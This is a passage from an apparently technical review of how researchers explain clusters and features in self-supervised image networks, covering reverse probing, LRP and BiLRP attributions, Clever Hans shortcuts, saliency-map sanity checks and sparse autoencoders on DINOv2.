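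$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(c \mid y)] = H(c \mid y) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y)\big)\big],$$

where $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so the loss is at least $H(c \mid y)$, and

$$I(c;y) \ge H(c) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(c \mid y)].$$

With 1,000 equally large clusters, $H(c)$ is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the probe's loss is 2.1, the attributes remove at least 4.8 of that uncertainty, or about 70%.

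The loss must be measured on images the probe did not train on, because a probe that memorised its training images would make the information look too high. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi held out 20% of the images for this purpose. They also used a linear probe, which limits memorisation and is easy to interpret because each cluster has one weight per attribute, and its score is the sum of the weights of the attributes present.

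They report NMI and adjusted NMI. The adjusted version is calculated from two groupings, so the scores apparently compare the probe's top-ranked cluster with the actual one. SwAV's NMI of 69.2 and adjusted NMI of 61.7, both out of 100, imply that random predictions would have an NMI of about 20.

### Red and blue squares and circles

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi illustrate the difference between the two kinds of probe with coloured shapes. Suppose a network gives each image two features, which place the images in four tight groups:

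| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Red squares | (−1, 1) |
| Blue squares | (−1, −1) |
| Red circles | (1, −1) |
| Blue circles | (1, 1) |

An ordinary probe identifies the shape perfectly, because the first feature is negative for squares and positive for circles. Colour is harder, because no straight line separates the red groups, which are at opposite corners, from the blue groups at the other two corners.

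Training with cross-entropy does not find a line that gets three of the four groups right, although one exists. Let $t$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The probe computes a score $s(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, and its loss for an image is $\log(1 + e^{-t\,s(x)})$. The positions of the two red groups add up to (0, 0), as do those of the two blue groups, and $b$ cancels between the colours, so the average of $t\,s(x)$ is zero for any $w$ and $b$. Because the loss is a convex function of $t\,s(x)$, its average is at least its value at zero, which is $\log 2$. Setting $w$ and $b$ to zero achieves this minimum, so the trained probe gives red and blue a probability of 50% each for every image.

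Now k-means sorts the images into four clusters, and the reverse probe receives two attributes, $r$ (1 for red, −1 for blue) and $s$ (1 for square, −1 for circle). For a cluster whose images have the values $r'$ and $s'$, it can use the score $3(rr' + ss')$. For a red square, this score is 6 for the correct cluster, 0 for the clusters of blue squares and red circles, and −6 for the cluster of blue circles. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 99.5% for the correct cluster. The loss is about 0.005, so the attributes account for at least 1.38 of the total entropy of log 4, or 1.39.

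The features therefore contain a group that people would call "red squares", although no single direction in them represents "red". A more flexible ordinary probe could also have found the colours, so the example mainly shows a weakness of linear probes.

The reverse probe has the same weakness because it is also linear. With only two clusters, k-means could split the four groups by their second feature, putting red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles. Colour and shape together would then determine the cluster exactly, but the reverse probe would be at chance and the lower bound would be zero, because the argument about opposite corners now applies to the attributes. So a low score can mean that the probe was too simple. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a general problem with probes, since their accuracy depends on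 their own capacity as well as on the features. It also notes that researchers disagree about the remedy.

### Ranking networks by their clusters

For the main experiment, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi froze each trained network, computed its features for the ImageNet training images and ran k-means with $K = 1{,}000$. They repeated the clustering five times and trained a reverse probe on each result.

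People had supplied only the ImageNet labels. Nearly all the other attributes came from models trained on other datasets:

| Kind of attribute | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 1,000 | French horn, hockey puck |
| Other objects | 691 | person, human hand |
| Scenes | 467 | volcano, enclosed area |
| Materials and backgrounds | 114 | wood, snow |
| Textures and colours | 58 | striped, red |
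| Text, mood and photographic style | 13 | blurry image, painting |

The researchers argue that errors in these predicted attributes matter little compared with the noise in the relation between attributes and clusters, but do not measure this. They acknowledge that the mood predictions were somewhat unreliable.

The next table gives the main results. Where a method appears more than once for the same architecture, its rows go from shortest to longest training.

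| Network | Linear probe accuracy | NMI | Adjusted NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 71.45 | 64.49 |
| DeepCluster-v2, ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 70.85 | 64.01 |
| DeepCluster-v2, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 69.44 | 62.12 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 69.18 | 61.68 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 69.09 | 61.66 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.79 | 61.19 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.73 | 61.18 |
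| Supervised, ResNet-50 | – | 83.20 | 78.82 |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 76.7% | 79.06 | 73.67 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 78.2% | 81.46 | 76.70 |
| Supervised, vision transformer | – | 94.36 | 93.13 |

The supervised networks have an advantage because they trained on the same images and ImageNet labels that the probe receives. Their scores are better treated as a rough upper limit than as a fair comparison.

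The paper's text ranks MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, first among the self-supervised ResNet-50s on three of the four measures, but the table supports this for only two, adjusted NMI and the probe's accuracy. OBoW scores slightly higher on NMI, at 71.50. OBoW trains a network to predict which local patterns from a learned vocabulary occur in an image.

The standard deviation of NMI across the five clusterings of each network in the table was at most 0.12 points. This reflects only the randomness of k-means. Retraining a network from new random weights could change its score by more, so differences of about a point are weak evidence about the methods.

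### Does training with clusters make clusters easier to explain?

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi conclude that methods with a clustering step generally score higher than other methods of similar linear accuracy. The clearest case is PCL-v2, which adds clustering to contrastive learning. Its NMI was 68.89 and its linear accuracy 67.6%, compared with 64.76 and 67.7% for the shorter-trained MoCo-v2. The original SeLa's NMI was also about four points higher than the original MoCo's, though its linear accuracy was 0.9 points higher too.

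The pattern is much weaker among the most accurate networks. SwAV trains with clusters, but at a linear accuracy of 74.6% its NMI was more than two points below MoCo-v3's. BYOL, which learns only from agreement between views, had an NMI of 70.48 at a linear accuracy of 74.4%. That was well above SwAV's NMI and close to that of the shorter-trained DeepCluster-v2. With longer training, DeepCluster-v2's linear accuracy rose but its NMI fell by 1.4 points, to about the same level as that of Barlow Twins (69.37), which uses no clusters.

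The conclusion also depends on which methods count as clustering. The paper groups DINO with BYOL, but Govindarajan and colleagues treat DINO's prototypes as clusters. Counting DINO as a clustering method would add another exception, at least for the ResNet-50.

A test based on k-means might favour networks that trained on k-means labels. The researchers reply that MoCo-v3 and OBoW scored highest, and that SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 trained with different clustering algorithms and 3,000 clusters. They add that the ranking changed little between 1,000 and 3,000 clusters. This rules out a simple advantage from using the same algorithm. But training on any cluster labels may pull features into compact groups, which k-means finds easily. A network that spread the same information over directions that hardly affect the distances between images, as the speech networks did with tone, would score lower.

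### What scenes and materials add

To find out which attributes matter, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi first trained the probe on ImageNet labels alone, then added one group of attributes at a time. The table gives the resulting change in NMI.

| Network | ImageNet labels alone | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
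| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Scenes and materials each raised DeepCluster-v2's score almost as much as the 691 additional kinds of object did. Its clusters therefore reflect an object's surroundings as well as its class. MoCo-v3's clusters follow the ImageNet labels more closely, and adding scenes or materials raises its score only a little.

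Extra attributes cannot reduce the true mutual information, so the negative entries must be estimation errors, for example from overfitting. Because these errors are as large as 0.38, the gain of 0.12 from textures is meaningless.

The predicted attributes can also replace much of the information in the ImageNet labels. Without those labels, the other attributes together gave DeepCluster-v2 an NMI of 63.25, almost the same as the labels alone. A linear model could predict an image's ImageNet label from these attributes only 46.8% of the time, so they don't just duplicate the labels.

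To see what the extra attributes contribute, the researchers looked for pairs of clusters that the probe often confused when it had only ImageNet labels, but could separate once it had another group of attributes. In one such pair from MoCo-v2, both clusters fit the label "French horn", but one contained horns with people and the other horns without. Adding objects separated them, because "person", "human hand" and "human face" had very different weights for the two clusters. A person could easily describe the first cluster as "person playing the French horn", but ImageNet's single labels cannot express that combination.

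Other pairs of clusters differed in their scenes, such as volcanoes and mountains with creeks, or flying and perched birds. Textures helped distinguish peacocks with open plumage from those with closed plumage. The researchers selected these pairs because an attribute explained the difference unusually well, so the examples do not show how many neighbouring clusters differ this clearly.

They also trained new probes on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and DeepCluster-v2 again scored higher than SwAV, SeLa-v2 and MoCo-v2. They then applied the ImageNet probes, without further training, to ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of object photographs. The probe for DeepCluster-v2 predicted the right cluster for 19.7% of images, compared with 47.2% on ImageNet. The models that supply the attributes may make more mistakes on ObjectNet, or the clusters may contain different things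 there. Either way, a list of attributes that describes a cluster on one dataset may describe it poorly on another.

### Attributes outside the list

A reverse probe can only use attributes that someone has chosen in advance. If no attribute corresponds to felt-like material, the cluster of felt-like images will look partly unexplained, or the probe will describe it with whatever listed attributes occur there. The list also records only whether an attribute is present, so a large horn in the foreground counts the same as a small one in the background.

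Recent research on individual neurons offers ways to extend both the list of attributes and their combinations. *Network Dissection* matched each filter with one concept. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), later methods describe a neuron with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog", or with a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The weighted sum resembles a reverse probe's weights for a cluster.

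A formula is easier to read than hundreds of weights but harder to find. With 1,000 concepts and three connectives, such as AND, OR and AND NOT, there are about nine billion formulas of up to three concepts. Methods usually build formulas one concept at a time and keep only the most promising. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human annotations with a segmentation model that can mark any concept a user types in. Applied to clusters, this would let a researcher add "felt" after noticing it, but someone would still have to think of each new concept.

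Language models can also propose the attributes. In *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025), a language model suggests concepts that fit a user's request, another model scores every image on each concept, and k-means groups the images by these scores. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model to propose concepts that describe an image and distinguish it from others. Both methods produce their own readable groups or features rather than explaining clusters that another network has already formed, but their concepts could serve as the input to a reverse probe.

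*Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) describes clusters by absent concepts as well as present ones. Its dog cluster scores high on "four-legged mammal" and low on "ocean", "wings" and "sails". Absent concepts can help to separate neighbouring clusters, as with the French horns that have no player. But "no ocean" is true of so many clusters that it adds little unless the nearest other cluster contains images of the sea.

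### Predicting a cluster without explaining its cause

The word "person" predicts which French horn cluster an image belongs to, but, as with the scanned drawings, the network may have relied on something else, such as stage lighting. The probe's weights cannot show which clue mattered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations instead of causal variables as one of their two main challenges. Tests that change parts of the image can give better evidence of what the network used.

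Correlations between attributes cause a related problem. If "beach" and "sand" nearly always occur together, the probe could divide the weight between them in many ways with almost the same loss. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this in speech and text networks. They also predict from attributes to features, but they reconstruct the features themselves instead of cluster numbers. They then remove one group of attributes at a time and measure how much the share of unexplained variance,

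$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}},$$

rises. Here $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the sum of squared reconstruction errors and $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the features. A group that only repeats information from the others will hardly change the result when it is removed.

In the speech network wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the speaker's identity from the reconstruction raised the unexplained variance less than removing the phonetic attributes did. A property can thus be easy to read from the features while accounting for little of the variation that k-means depends on. The same removal test on DeepCluster-v2 would show how much scenes contribute beyond the other attributes on the list. It would still test only correlation, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge of their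 own results, and groups with more attributes could appear more important because of their size.

### Clusters made after training

The reverse-probing experiment uses different clusters from those used to train the networks. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi made 1,000 new clusters from the trained ResNet-50's 2,048 features. During training, DeepCluster-v2 used three separate groupings of 3,000 clusters each, made from a 128-number summary of those features and updated every epoch. The new clusters may therefore combine images that had different pseudo-labels, or separate images that shared one.

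The comparison of SeLa and SCAN mentioned earlier tested both the methods' own labels and k-means clusters made after training. Replacing a method's own labels with k-means clusters raised NMI from 62.02 to 64.66 for SeLa and lowered it from 73.76 to 69.02 for SCAN. (The paper also gives 73.76 as the adjusted NMI of SCAN's own labels, which must be a misprint, since the adjustment always lowers an imperfect score.) Clusters made after training can thus be either easier or harder to explain than the pseudo-labels, and finding out which is true for DeepCluster-v2 requires testing its actual labels.

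The French horn example shows that the finished features of MoCo-v2 separate horns with players from horns without them. The two clusters cannot be the reason the features developed that way, because MoCo-v2 never trained on cluster numbers.

The original DeepCluster was not among the networks tested, but Facebook's list of its last-epoch clusters would allow a reverse probe on real pseudo-labels. The same split would leave only about 26 images per cluster for testing. The results would need careful correction for chance because, judging from SeLa's scores, random predictions reach an NMI of about 44 with 3,000 clusters. Researchers would also have to assemble the attributes again, since in November 2025 the official repository, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, still listed its code, models and data as "coming soon".

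## Which parts of an image put it in a cluster

The images in a cluster may share a feature that the network didn't use to group them, as with the scanned drawings. Attribution methods try to identify what the network did use by scoring how much each part of an image contributed to one of the network's outputs. Researchers usually draw these scores as a heat map. The simplest method covers part of the image and measures how far the output falls. Others calculate the scores from the network's weights, for instance by using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Most research on such explanations has focused on supervised models, as Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya note in *Explainable clustering*.

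The network first turns an image's pixels into features, and k-means then assigns the image to a cluster by comparing those features with the centroids. The comparison is easy to explain exactly, but the step from pixels to features is not.

### From features to a cluster

An image with features $x$ is nearer to centroid $c$ than to centroid $k$ if $\lVert x-k\rVert^2 - \lVert x-c\rVert^2$ is positive. The terms in $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancel, which leaves

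$$2(c-k)\cdot x + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so anyone who has the centroids can see how much each feature contributes.

Suppose the first feature measures fur and the second measures grass. The centroids are at (3,3) for dogs on grass, (3,0) for dogs indoors, and (0,3) for empty lawns. A photograph at (3,2) is closest to the first centroid, so it belongs with the dogs on grass. Compared with dogs indoors, the formula gives 2(0,3)·(3,2) + 9 − 18 = 3, and fur has a weight of zero because both centroids have the same amount of it. Compared with empty lawns, it gives 2(3,0)·(3,2) + 9 − 18 = 9, and grass has a weight of zero for the same reason. Although every image in the cluster shows a dog, fur doesn't help separate this photograph from dogs indoors, the nearest other cluster. An explanation of why an image is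 in one cluster therefore has to specify which other cluster it is being compared with.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, use this formula to rewrite k-means as a small network. Its first layer computes the left side for every rival centroid $k$, giving a value $h_k$. The second layer takes a smooth version of the minimum, because an image belongs to the cluster only if it beats every rival:

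$$f_c = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-\beta h_k}.$$

For a large $\beta$, this score is positive when k-means would choose cluster $c$ and negative otherwise. All the weights come from the centroids, so the new layers need no training.

Placing these layers on top of the feature extractor gives one network that takes in pixels and outputs a cluster score. Kauffmann and colleagues explain this score with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the process layer by layer down to the pixels. If a unit with a score of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get scores of 4 and 2. At the layer that takes the minimum, most of the score goes to the comparison with the closest rival cluster. In the dog example with $\beta = 1$, the comparison with dogs indoors receives 99.8% of it.

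Kauffmann and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, with the clusters fixed to the ten true digits. For a 3, much of the evidence came from two blank areas at its left edge, where extra ink would turn it into an 8. Blank areas can therefore be a reason an image belongs to a cluster, which a person might not notice by looking through the cluster. To check the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the evidence for the cluster fell. It fell faster than with two simple gradient methods. Two slower methods did better still, but they had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test.

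Each of these small networks tests one cluster against all the others, so a full explanation needs as many networks as there are clusters. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) notes this when applying the method to stock-market data. DeepCluster would need 10,000 networks, although they could all share one feature extractor.

### Clusters of radio signals

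*XAI for Self-supervised Clustering of Wireless Spectrum Activity* (Milosheski, Cerar and colleagues, 2023) explains both stages for a network trained in the same way as DeepCluster. Its images are spectrograms, which show the strength of radio signals by time and frequency. Fifteen days of recordings from a band used by short-range devices gave 423,904 square images, each covering 25.6 seconds. The training method comes from *Self-supervised Learning for Clustering of Wireless Spectrum Activity* (Milosheski, Cerar and colleagues, 2022), which adapted DeepCluster to spectrograms and cut the number of trainable weights by up to a factor of ten. K-means sorted the images into 24 clusters using 20 PCA directions, and ran every 15 epochs instead of every epoch.

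The researchers built a decision tree to explain the clusters in terms of the 20 directions. Each branching point tests a yes-or-no condition, such as whether direction 3 exceeds some value, and each cluster has one leaf. Their algorithm keeps the tree shallow so that each cluster needs few tests. They linked pixels to features with guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They also averaged the images in each cluster to see what the cluster typically contains.

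One branch of the tree, defined by directions 1 and 3, held seven clusters with a bright horizontal stripe, typical of a common standard for low-power devices. These clusters differed in the position of the stripe, which depends on where the researchers happened to cut the recording into squares. An eighth cluster in this branch showed varying background activity instead, and its leaf had the most errors in the branch. Three clusters elsewhere in the tree contained no transmissions, and one came mostly from a different part of the band. Since the images are not labelled with their frequency, the network presumably detected it from the background.

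Running k-means again on the same features changed only the numbering of the clusters, but grouping simple images into 24 clusters is much easier than grouping photographs into 10,000, as DeepCluster does.

The heat maps show which pixels supported the network's prediction, but no map shows which pixels determine the directions, such as 1 and 3, that the tree refers to. In the published examples, the heat maps highlight transmissions, as one would hope. Milosheski and colleagues did not report covering the highlighted areas to see whether the predicted cluster changed.

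### Dividing a similarity among pairs of parts

K-means groups images whose features are close together, so it also helps to know why a network gives two images similar features. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP for this purpose. They measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the two images' values for each feature and adds up the results. LRP divides each feature's value among the parts of each image. If $R_{im}$ is the share of feature $m$ that comes from part $i$ of the first image, and $R'_{i'm}$ the share from part $i'$ of the second, then the pair of parts receives the score

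$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}.$$

Suppose two photographs each show an angler holding a fish. The angler accounts for all of feature 1, which is 2 in one photograph and 3 in the other, and the fish accounts for all of feature 2, which is 1 in both. The similarity is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The anglers contribute 6 of this and the fish only 1, even though a viewer might say the photographs are alike because both show fish.

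Real photographs come with no correct answer to check BiLRP's attributions against, so Eberle and colleagues first tested it on a small network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matching pairs more accurately than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, a network trained on labels, which gave similar features to successive frames of a footballer taking a corner kick. BiLRP attributed a sizeable part of that similarity to the corner flag, which stayed still, so the similarity does not by itself show that VGG-16 can recognise the player as he moves.

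BiLRP could explain k-means clusters too. A centroid is the average of its members' features, so $c \cdot x$ is the average similarity between image $x$ and the members of the cluster. The term $2(c-k)\cdot x$ compares the image's average similarity to one cluster with its average similarity to the other, and BiLRP could divide each similarity among pairs of parts. For DeepCluster, the features would have to be taken after the whitening and length normalisation that precede k-means.

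### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching people's gestures, as Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*. Researchers use the name for models that give correct answers based on irrelevant features. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for this in networks trained without class labels. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. (BIFOLD is the Berlin institute where the team works.)

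The networks examined with BiLRP were not trained on cluster labels. CLIP and its medical version, PubMedCLIP, are trained to match images with captions. SimCLR is a contrastive method, and Barlow Twins is trained to produce similar features for different views of the same image while keeping those features uncorrelated with each other. The results are evidence about what can go wrong when training without human-provided class labels, but not about DeepCluster itself.

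In the medical test, PubMedCLIP produced similar features for chest X-rays of different COVID-19 patients, and BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the images instead of to the lungs. A classifier trained on these features reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on the COVID-negative images from one source, a single hospital, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of those from the other, a mixed online collection.

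That 40% is 10 of 25 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. The cause is also uncertain. All the positive images came from the online collection, while most of the negative training images came from the hospital. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the source, from the text or from something else, would make the same errors. Erasing the text and retesting the images would help show whether the text was responsible.

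Kauffmann and colleagues tested the consequences on ImageNet photographs. They trained linear classifiers on each network's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner, so they added a similar logo to every truck image. It had also shown that the networks trained without class labels matched fish photographs by the people holding the catch, so they tested the classifiers only on fish photographs that included people, weighted so that the presence of a person no longer helped to predict the kind of fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

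| Network | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is the most convincing because the researchers edited the images so that only the logo differed. CLIP lost 4.5 points of accuracy, and 55% of its errors on these images were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other networks. When the researchers removed the five parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%.

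For fish, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% once the presence of people became uninformative. SimCLR fell too, but it did just as badly on photographs without people, so its drop is weak evidence that people misled it. The weighting also limits the test to the equivalent of at most 160 photographs, so the 75.6% has a standard error of at least three points. The errors are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. In more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins chose one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

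Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that random cropping causes this reliance on people. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so detecting the person is enough to match two crops of the same image. DeepCluster also trains on random crops and could well have learned to rely on people, but this would help only if a person's presence helped predict which cluster k-means had assigned the photograph to.

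Another of their tests is relevant to k-means because both use squared distances. They detected faulty products by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good ones. Part of the distance came from fine detail spread over the whole picture, most of it irrelevant. When they shrank the photographs with a smoother method, this detail disappeared and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Many small differences could decide an image's cluster in the same way, particularly after whitening has enlarged the minor ones.

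### Can the heat maps be trusted?

A heat map that highlights the right object looks convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, the method in the radio study, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

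Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that a random network's map may be hard to tell from the correct one because of the images used in the test. If a picture contains a single object, both maps may highlight it. They therefore joined pairs of photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

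This supports guided backpropagation as a method, but it doesn't validate the radio maps. A transmission covers at most about a tenth of a spectrogram, and the rest is mostly empty, so an untrained network might also highlight the transmission. Running guided backpropagation on a randomised copy of the radio network would show whether the maps depend on training.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that some versions of LRP pass on only positive contributions, so differences between starting scores fade from layer to layer. Suppose each layer passes two-thirds of a unit's score to the unit below and one-third to that unit's neighbour. If all the score starts on one of two units, the split is 67 to 33 after one layer. After five layers it is 50.2 to 49.8, nearly the same as if the score had started on the other unit. In one of the paper's examples, the maps for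 "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. This would be a serious fault when explaining clusters, because the choice between two clusters depends entirely on the last layers.

BiLRP is less vulnerable to this problem because it keeps negative contributions, though it usually gives positive ones more weight. If the problem affected it, every feature would have nearly the same map, and BiLRP would connect the most prominent parts of two images whether or not they matched. Its success with the digit sequences is evidence against this, but the network used there had only three layers.

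Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend guided backpropagation and LRP, which some of them helped to develop. They prove that maps of pure noise do extremely well in the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface should remain irrelevant whatever the top layers do. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions of images and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that pass the randomisation test.

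The dispute is partly about what each test can prove. A map that survives randomisation may be faithful to the lower layers and still reveal little about why the network chose one cluster over another. Changing the image tests that choice directly. It also avoids LRP's linear approximation of the network's calculations around a reference input, which *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes as a limitation. That approximation may be poor for a change as large as removing a person.

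### Testing DeepCluster and DINO

A similar test of DeepCluster would need the centroids, which the program discards. Researchers could estimate them by averaging the features of the images in each cluster on Facebook's list, but the released weights have probably had another epoch of training since that clustering. It would be safer to repeat the training and save the weights, whitening and centroids together. Researchers could then compare each image's cluster with the next-nearest cluster and calculate which parts of the image favour one over the other.

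The next step would be to change those parts. For a cluster of scanned drawings, researchers could remove any trace of the scanner and keep the pen lines, or scan the same drawings on another machine. If the drawings moved to a different cluster, the trace mattered. As a comparison, they would also need to make changes of similar size elsewhere in the image, because any edited picture is unusual input for a network and may change cluster just for that reason.

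DINO keeps its prototypes, but many of them are copies. A prototype's closest competitor is often its copy, so $c-k$ is almost zero and there is almost no difference to explain. Researchers would have to merge the copies first. The ResNet-50 version of DINO would be the easiest place to start, because Kauffmann and colleagues already used BiLRP on networks of that type. Researchers could repeat the fish test on it without using the prototypes, then check whether removing the angler from a photograph changes its merged cluster more often than removing the fish does.

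## Sparse features and readable prototypes in place of clusters

K-means assigns each photograph to one cluster, so a single cluster number might have to represent a fish, an angler, a lake and a blurred background. Removing the angler changes one of these, but k-means can reflect the change only by moving the whole photograph to another cluster. Some researchers therefore describe features as sums of simpler parts instead of sorting them into groups. Others change the training so that people can interpret the units it produces.

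### From one entry to several

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the features of another, finished network. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ called entries, and rewrites each image's features as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes a score for every entry from the features $x$. In the common TopK version, it then keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its score $z_j$ and adds up the results:

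$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } K \text{ of the } z_j \text{ above zero}.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. The entries have no names, so people still have to look at the images that activate an entry and guess what it stands for.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that k-means solves the same problem under the stricter condition that exactly one $z_j$ equals 1 and the rest are zero. The dictionary entries are then the centroids.

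Suppose a horn on its own has the features (3,0), a person on their own (0,2), and a person playing the horn (3,2). A dictionary with the entries (1,0) and (0,1) reproduces all three exactly, and the player is 3 times the first entry plus 2 times the second. With two clusters, k-means puts the horn and the player together at (3,1) and loses the difference between them, so it needs a third cluster for the combination. With 20 properties that occur independently, 20 entries are enough, but k-means would need a cluster for each of about a million combinations.

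In practice, dictionaries usually have far more entries than the feature vector has dimensions, because networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions. Infinitely many sums of entries can then produce the same features, and the limit $K$ narrows the choice.

### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the features of DINOv2. DINOv2 cuts an image into square patches and computes a feature vector of 768 numbers for each. The autoencoder approximates each vector as a weighted sum of about eight dictionary entries, and these sums account for more than 88% of the variation in the features.

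To find out which entries a task uses, the researchers examined linear probes. For a probe with weights $w$, entry $j$ adds $\mathbb{E}[z_j]\,\langle d_j, w\rangle$ to the output on average. Classification used the most entries, probably because its probe has many more outputs than the others. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, used fewer, and its 50 most important entries all fire along the outlines of objects. Depth estimation used the fewest. When the researchers removed particular cues from photographs, for instance by blurring away shadows, the depth entries fell into three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and sudden changes in texture.

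Hundreds of dictionary entries fire only on the registers, extra slots in the network that belong to no patch. These entries respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A dictionary can list such properties separately from the object, whereas k-means has to mix them with the object when it assigns a cluster.

For rabbits, foxes, cats and several other classes, one of the three most important entries fires almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these entries "Elsewhere". They stop firing when the researchers cover the animal, so they do not simply detect background. The researchers interpret them as a learned negation, meaning roughly "the rabbit is in this picture, but not in this patch".

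The covering test shows that background patches carry information about the animal, but "negation" may be too strong a word. Only about eight entries can describe a patch, so more specific entries for ears or fur may displace this one on the rabbit itself. Either way, Fel and colleagues are right to warn that a heat map of such an entry is misleading, because it highlights the grass even though the signal depends on the rabbit.

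### Regions instead of directions

A dictionary treats each concept as a direction, so an image can always have more of it. Fel and colleagues found several patterns that fit this view poorly. Some pairs of entries point in nearly opposite directions and represent opposites, such as white and black shirts. Three entries are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom.

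They propose instead that a patch's features are a sum of mixtures. Each mixture blends a few extreme examples, called archetypes, so a patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use, then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

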